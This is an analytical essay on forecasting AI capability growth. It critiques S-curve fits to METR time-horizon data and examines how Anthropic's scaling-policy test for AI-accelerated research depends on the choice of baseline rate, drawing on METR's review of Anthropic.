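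The paper also fits a simpler curve to the same data. That curve implies that time horizons would never get much beyond three hours, and METR has since measured far longer ones. The two-part forecast is harder to test, but METR's later results show no sign of the slowdown it predicts.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues' formula for a model's time horizon $h$ is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, k\, r(d)\big)$$

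Here $d$ is the model's release date, $b$ is base ability and $r$ is reasoning ability. The switch $k$ equals 1 if the developer trained the model to reason and its thinking mode is on, and 0 otherwise. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each part. The bracket multiplies base ability for a reasoning model and equals 1 for a non-reasoning model, so that only base ability counts there.

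In the main version, each part follows its own S-curve:

$$b(d) = \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad r(d) = \sigma(\theta_1 d + \theta_2)$$

An S-curve grows by a nearly constant percentage each month while it is small. Its monthly gain is largest at its turning point, halfway to its ceiling, and then shrinks as the curve levels off.

Two such curves can look like steady exponential growth when multiplied together, provided that one takes off as the other slows. The numbers in this example are invented:

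| Year | Base ability | Reasoning multiplier | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 32 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 48 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 54 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 56 |

The time horizon doubles every year for five years, although base ability has almost stopped growing by year 4. Extending the trend from year 5 would give 256 for year 8, which is more than four times too high. Only a third technology could keep the doubling going.

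Ge and colleagues prove a general result for a simplified version of the model, a product of $k$ equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Here $k$ is the number of curves, not the switch. Before the first turning point, the product grows like $e^{kx}$, where $x$ is time. Its growth rate then falls as each curve levels off, and after the last turning point the product stays close to its ceiling.

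In this simplified version the percentage growth rate can only fall, so it can't produce the acceleration seen in METR's data in 2024. The full formula can, because it adds 1 to the reasoning term. The multiplier hardly changes while the 1 is much larger than the reasoning term, but once reasoning is strong, its growth passes almost fully into the time horizon. The theorem therefore shows how growth could end, but the explanation of the acceleration depends on the fitted formula.

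### The data and the fits

Ge and colleagues used METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, on the older set of 170 tasks. They looked for the parameters that best explained which tasks each model solved. They tried S-curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) as shapes for the two parts. They also fitted a single S-curve directly to the time horizons, without separating base ability from reasoning.

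The table gives the mean squared error for each fit. The last column is its square root, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |

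In the best two-part fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. For the single S-curve, it is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

The authors wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They acknowledge that they measured every error on the same data they used for fitting, that their formula has more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two parts multiply. They also note that a fuller account would split progress into more than two parts. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a bolder title but the same aim, and it calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

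### Errors in minutes favour the newest models

The table of errors is weak evidence for S-curves, partly because it measures errors in raw minutes. GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and METR gives GPT-5 about 137. A curve that puts GPT-4 at 8 minutes is off by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a curve that misses GPT-5 by 10% adds 188. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-4's error would count about 50 times as much as GPT-5's. Epoch AI used logarithms when it compared curves in April.

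A few models from 2025 therefore largely determine which curve has the lowest error in minutes. Their time horizons are also poorly measured, because *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in METR's data that take a person between one and four hours.

The fits also had different goals, as Ge and colleagues point out. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, while the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table. The formula with two exponentials becomes a single exponential when $\gamma_2$ is zero, so it is at least as flexible as METR's curve and could match it if fitted in the same way. Its error in the table is more than eight times as large as METR's because the researchers fitted it differently.

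Splitting base ability from reasoning doesn't improve the fit by this measure either. The single S-curve has about an eighth of the two-part model's error and uses fewer parameters, though it was fitted to this measure and the two-part model wasn't. The case for the split depends on its account of progress, in which base models stopped improving and later gains came from reasoning.

### What the data show about base ability after 2024

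Seven of the 15 models are reasoning models. The last non-reasoning model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 30 days before the estimated turning point for base ability. The data therefore include no direct measurement of base ability after the turning point.

For later models, METR's results give only the product of the two parts. GPT-5's 137 minutes could be a base ability of 50 minutes multiplied by 2.7, or 100 minutes multiplied by 1.4. In the first case, most of the progress since 2024 came from reasoning, and in the second, much more came from better base models. The formula separates the two parts by assuming that each follows a smooth S-curve, so its turning points depend heavily on that assumption.

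The forecast puts the turning point of the S-curve for base ability in November 2024. An S-curve's turning point is halfway to its ceiling, so base ability could at most double after that date. The ECI provides a rough outside check on this limit. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3, and Qwen3-Max, which appears to have been tested without thinking, scored 143.8 eleven months later. Epoch roughly equates five ECI points with one doubling of the time horizon, so this 9.5-point gain is almost two doublings. With the low end of Qwen3-Max's interval, 140.5, the gain is still slightly more than one doubling.

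This is only moderate evidence against an early plateau in base ability, because the conversion from ECI points is approximate and Qwen3-Max may have learned from the answers of reasoning models. The formula would count any resulting improvement as base ability, because its switch depends on whether the tested model has reasoning training and has its thinking mode on.

A single S-curve for base ability also cannot represent a second wave of growth. Some observers think Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, were the first models since GPT-4 to gain much capability from a large increase in pre-training. If so, progress in base models may have paused while companies built bigger data centres, and a curve fitted during the pause would wrongly show a ceiling.

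### The single S-curve and its three-hour ceiling

METR's best time horizon on 6 June 2025 was o3's, which Kwa and colleagues put at around 110 minutes. If the curve in the simpler forecast was close to 100 minutes at its turning point, its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

The results for 2026 models use METR's enlarged set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured time horizon by 55% in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5 with the original ceiling and the two later models with the higher one.

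| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to over 20 h | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 3.1 |

METR published the result for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. That result alone did not refute the curve, because its interval extends well below 200 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A reader who cared about reliability could reasonably have seen a plateau then.

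The later results are much harder to reconcile with the forecast. The interval for Opus 4.6 barely reaches the adjusted ceiling, and the one for Mythos Preview lies entirely above it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80% success. Changes in METR's method can't account for gaps this large. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, whereas Mythos Preview's time horizon is three times the ceiling.

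METR had given a general reason to distrust such ceilings. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so when the data come only from that part, small differences between measurements can produce very different ceilings. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted an S-curve and found a turning point far in the future, whereas Ge and colleagues, who included a few more models and measured errors in minutes, found one in the past.

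### The forecast for June 2026

The two-part model allows growth to continue for longer than the single S-curve does. Its reasoning curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026, a year later than the single curve, so the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview don't test the predicted slowdown.

The turning points limit later growth. From June 2026 reasoning ability $r$ can at most double, so the multiplier $1 + \gamma_2 r$ must grow by less than a factor of two. Base ability is already more than halfway to its ceiling, so it must also grow by less than a factor of two. The time horizon therefore can't reach four times its June 2026 value. If base ability is already close to its ceiling, as the authors suppose, the time horizon can't even double.

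The main new evidence is METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites MIT Technology Review as reporting that METR added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

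The two-part model predicts a different pattern. An S-curve's percentage growth at its turning point is half its early rate, so doubling times should have been getting longer by mid-2026. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than the four months usually quoted for METR's earlier chart. But a slowdown in the last few months would barely affect a doubling time fitted over several years, and the new tasks may have changed the estimates.

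The time horizon in June 2026 is also uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* notes that only five of the 228 tasks then in use took 16 hours or more. If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 16 hours, a 40-hour working week for Astra would be 2.5 times as long, which exceeds the stricter limit. If it was 30 hours, Astra would be within that limit. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will pass even the fourfold limit in January 2027, so METR's next few results should be more decisive.

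Progress could still slow on work that METR's main tasks don't represent. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness at one point in time, so detecting a plateau would require repeating the tests on successive models.

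According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October 2026. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks lasting two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

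Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. After his own adjustments, he finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, 1/33 of the length that converting ECI scores to METR's scale would suggest. He also finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. This is some support for slower growth after June in messy, real work, but it doesn't show that growth in the same work was faster before June, as the two-part model requires.

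### Arguing from curves or from causes

Fitting curves to METR's data can't settle the matter alone. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum analysis, four different curves fit the results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Another forum post read the same series in the opposite way to Ge and colleagues, claiming that a curve running to infinity at a date in the near future fitted better than an exponential. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* replied that this conclusion came from an error and that the exponential fits better. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise METR's estimates in other respects, don't dispute the exponential growth, and point out that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons.

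Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, puts Ge and colleagues' forecast first in a list of S-curves whose plateaus were predicted too early, because the next model released was already well above the forecast curve. The article accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that a forecaster needs a reason to expect the flattening now. Its example of airspeed records resembles Ge and colleagues' theory. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each reached a limit, and the record stopped rising when nobody paid for a successor.

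Without such a reason, the article recommends assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and has a $2/(7+2)$, or 22%, chance of ending within the next two. But the result depends on when the trend began. If reasoning models started a new trend in September 2024, it was 20 months old in May 2026, and the same rule gives a 55% chance of its ending within two years. The rule therefore can't replace an argument about whether reasoning is a separate technology with its own limit.

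### Epoch's argument that reasoning gains would slow

A year earlier, Epoch AI had made an argument of that kind, based on compute, in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025). Epoch noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, almost certainly meaning compute for reasoning training, and had released o3 four months after o1. Like Ord later that year, Epoch expected such growth to end once reasoning training was no longer a small part of total training compute. After that, compute for reasoning training could grow only as fast as compute for the largest training runs, about 4x a year.

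Companies had published little about how much compute they used for reasoning training, so Epoch relied on the few available figures. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as R1's reinforcement learning. If reasoning training compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that scale in seven to eleven months. Its growth would then slow from about a thousandfold a year to fourfold, and Epoch thought improvements in reasoning models might slow as well.

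Epoch qualified this last step, noting that companies might run short of suitable problems even sooner or be held back by the cost of experiments. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

If the compute xAI used for reinforcement learning had caught up with its pre-training compute by the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute part of the argument seems to have come true quickly for at least one company. Yet the ECI record kept rising at the same rate, 14.9 points a year, both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and over the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

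So either other companies still had room to scale up reasoning training, or something else made up for the slower growth in compute. Infobae reports that METR's review of Anthropic found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

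## Choosing the normal rate when testing for AI-driven acceleration

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at the same rate before and after GPT-5, but Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster since October 2025. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic checks whether its rate of progress has doubled because of AI. The result depends on which earlier rate it counts as normal. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models now gain about 29 points a year. That is 4.5 times Epoch's slope for non-reasoning models and twice its slope for reasoning models, but slightly less than twice Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.

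### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research, and if a plausible cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

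If the normal rate is the fastest earlier rate, a recovery from a slow period doesn't count as a doubling. The record for non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, so almost any later progress would be at least double that.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but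 thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives later figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

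A slope can show only whether progress has already sped up. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether using the finished model would do so. A new model's effect on research will appear in the scores of later models, so a slope test can detect an acceleration late.

### METR's two slopes

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They fitted trends to the scores of released and internal models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, puts the slopes at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since then. METR estimates that the later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

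Much of the difference from Anthropic's 1.7 arises because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

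METR's ratio also depends on other choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its later speed-up was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.

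The measured rate also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had been fairly constant across generations, while its weakness in maths might be shrinking. A shrinking weakness would make the slope steeper, especially on an index with many maths tests, whereas a constant advantage raises every score without changing the slope.

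### What counts as double

The table shows the result of doubling several rates that an analyst could defend as normal. The first five rates come from Epoch's index. They include 8.3 points a year, from its December 2025 fit with one break.

| Models and period | Points a year | Rate needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning frontier, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Same line extended to Qwen3-Max | 7.9 | 15.8 |
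| Whole frontier before April 2024 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Non-reasoning frontier, Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Reasoning frontier since September 2024 | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Anthropic's models before October 2025, on AECI | 15 | 30 |

Reasoning models have improved by 14.2 points a year, more than double the first non-reasoning rate. Adding three later non-reasoning models to that trend line raises the rate needed for a doubling to 15.8 points a year, which reasoning models have not reached. If the normal rate is instead the reasoning models' own, which Epoch measured up to June 2026, a doubling would require 28.4 points a year.

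Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year would meet every requirement except the last. The last two requirements differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so meeting only one of them means little. The AECI may also have a somewhat different scale from Epoch's index, and only a ratio of two slopes on the same index is a proper test.

Anthropic's rule also depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained. The next table uses Epoch's September scores to show how much difference this makes. Each row ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

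| Starting model | Length of period | Points a year | Rate needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 12 months | 15.5 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 version | 8 months | 17.3 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 4 months | 21.9 | 44 |

The first row is close to METR's earlier slope of 15. The shorter periods set a much higher threshold, but errors in individual scores affect them more. The fastest of several short periods will usually be one in which such errors exaggerated the gain. If a four-month period counted as sustained, Anthropic could nearly triple its rate for the year without meeting the threshold.

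### Why reasoning models belong in the baseline

Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. Reasoning models raised benchmark scores, but the people who developed reasoning training in 2024 had little help from AI agents, which were still poor at research. Anyone who tested for this loop using 6.4 points a year as the normal rate would have mistaken gains from a human invention for gains from automated research.

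The same confusion may affect Anthropic's more recent speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came mainly from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's rate roughly doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic might have sped up then because it started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, with coding agents contributing little.

This would fit METR's estimate of 1.4 when all developers are included. But Anthropic released a model with a thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the break, so Anthropic's baseline already includes the first gains from reasoning. The late-2025 change would have to come from doing much more reasoning training or doing it better. METR, which had access to compute figures for many kinds of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes an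 increase in reinforcement learning compute a less likely cause, but people may still have developed better reasoning methods.

Treating every new rate as normal would cause the opposite error. Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.4 each year, starting from 15 points a year:

| Year | Points a year | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | – | – |
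| 1 | 21 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 29.4 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 41.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

An analyst who updates the baseline every year never sees the rate double, even though progress has become almost three times as fast. Anthropic's rule avoids this by using only rates from before AI contributed much. The baseline therefore rises with speed-ups that people achieved by themselves, such as reasoning training, but not with later ones caused by AI.

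Choosing the normal rate is difficult because it requires deciding when AI began to contribute much, which is part of what the test is meant to determine. If coding assistants had already sped up Anthropic's research by mid-2025, the earlier rate of 15 includes some of their effect, and the ratio of 1.9 understates AI's contribution. The ratio would be too high if the early period was slow for other reasons. According to Infobae, METR lists this as a possible source of error because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

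### A jump or a steeper line

Mythos Preview complicates the recent slope in the same way that o1 complicated Epoch's two lines. Suppose the true rate stays at $m$ points a year, but scores jump once by $J$ points halfway through a year of evenly spaced models. A least-squares line through that year has a slope of

$$m + 1.5J$$

A jump of about 9 points would therefore make a steady 15 points a year look like 29. METR's data don't fit a jump alone. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24, well short of a doubling, and by the formula a jump of only 3 points would make that 24 look like 29.

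A jump could have come from a larger training run or a new method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the advances behind the model and concluded that they had done so without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the part it is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the research is sensitive.

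Epoch's own index may now show a rise as well, but the evidence is one model on a revised scale, which isn't enough to establish a new slope. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch's reasoning line predicts about 168 for the middle of that month, and 174 is near the top of its 90% band. The same edition of the index puts GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in September, so Epoch's refitting has changed the scale.

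The distinction has a large effect on forecasts. Globaia reports that if Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off change and the new pace continues, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years of progress. METR's results can't yet distinguish between these cases.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

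METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The AI Futures Project converts a doubling with an 80% share into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. This matches a division on a logarithmic scale:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

On that scale, AI alone would double the rate only if the total speed-up reached $2^{1/0.8}$, or about 2.4. Cotra's account of the policy requires only that AI automation be a plausible cause of the overall doubling. A stricter reading, in which AI alone must double the rate, would make the threshold noticeably higher.

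Staff report much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Even if the individual estimates were accurate, overall progress would not necessarily speed up by the same factor. If AI made half the work in a project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

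METR had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A benchmark slope can reveal that kind of acceleration, but not its cause.

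### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can reproduce the ratio of METR's two slopes from public evidence, but not the argument that AI caused most of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, METR saw internal data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, spending on AI agents and the contributions of individual staff, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that material to judge whether better methods, more experiments or AI assistance caused most of the change.

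METR's own access was also limited, because Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and the roughly 15 interviews excluded certain topics. Globaia reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned review of how it splits compute between safety and capabilities work, so METR reached no conclusions about the split. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff disagreed about the results.

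To repeat the slope test properly, an outsider would need each model's results on the individual benchmarks, not just the points on a chart, to see whether a different mix of benchmarks changes the ratio. They would also need to date every model the same way. If they dated recent internal models by the end of training and older ones by public release, a typical two-month delay between training and release would put the recent models almost five points too high relative to the trend.

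Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.
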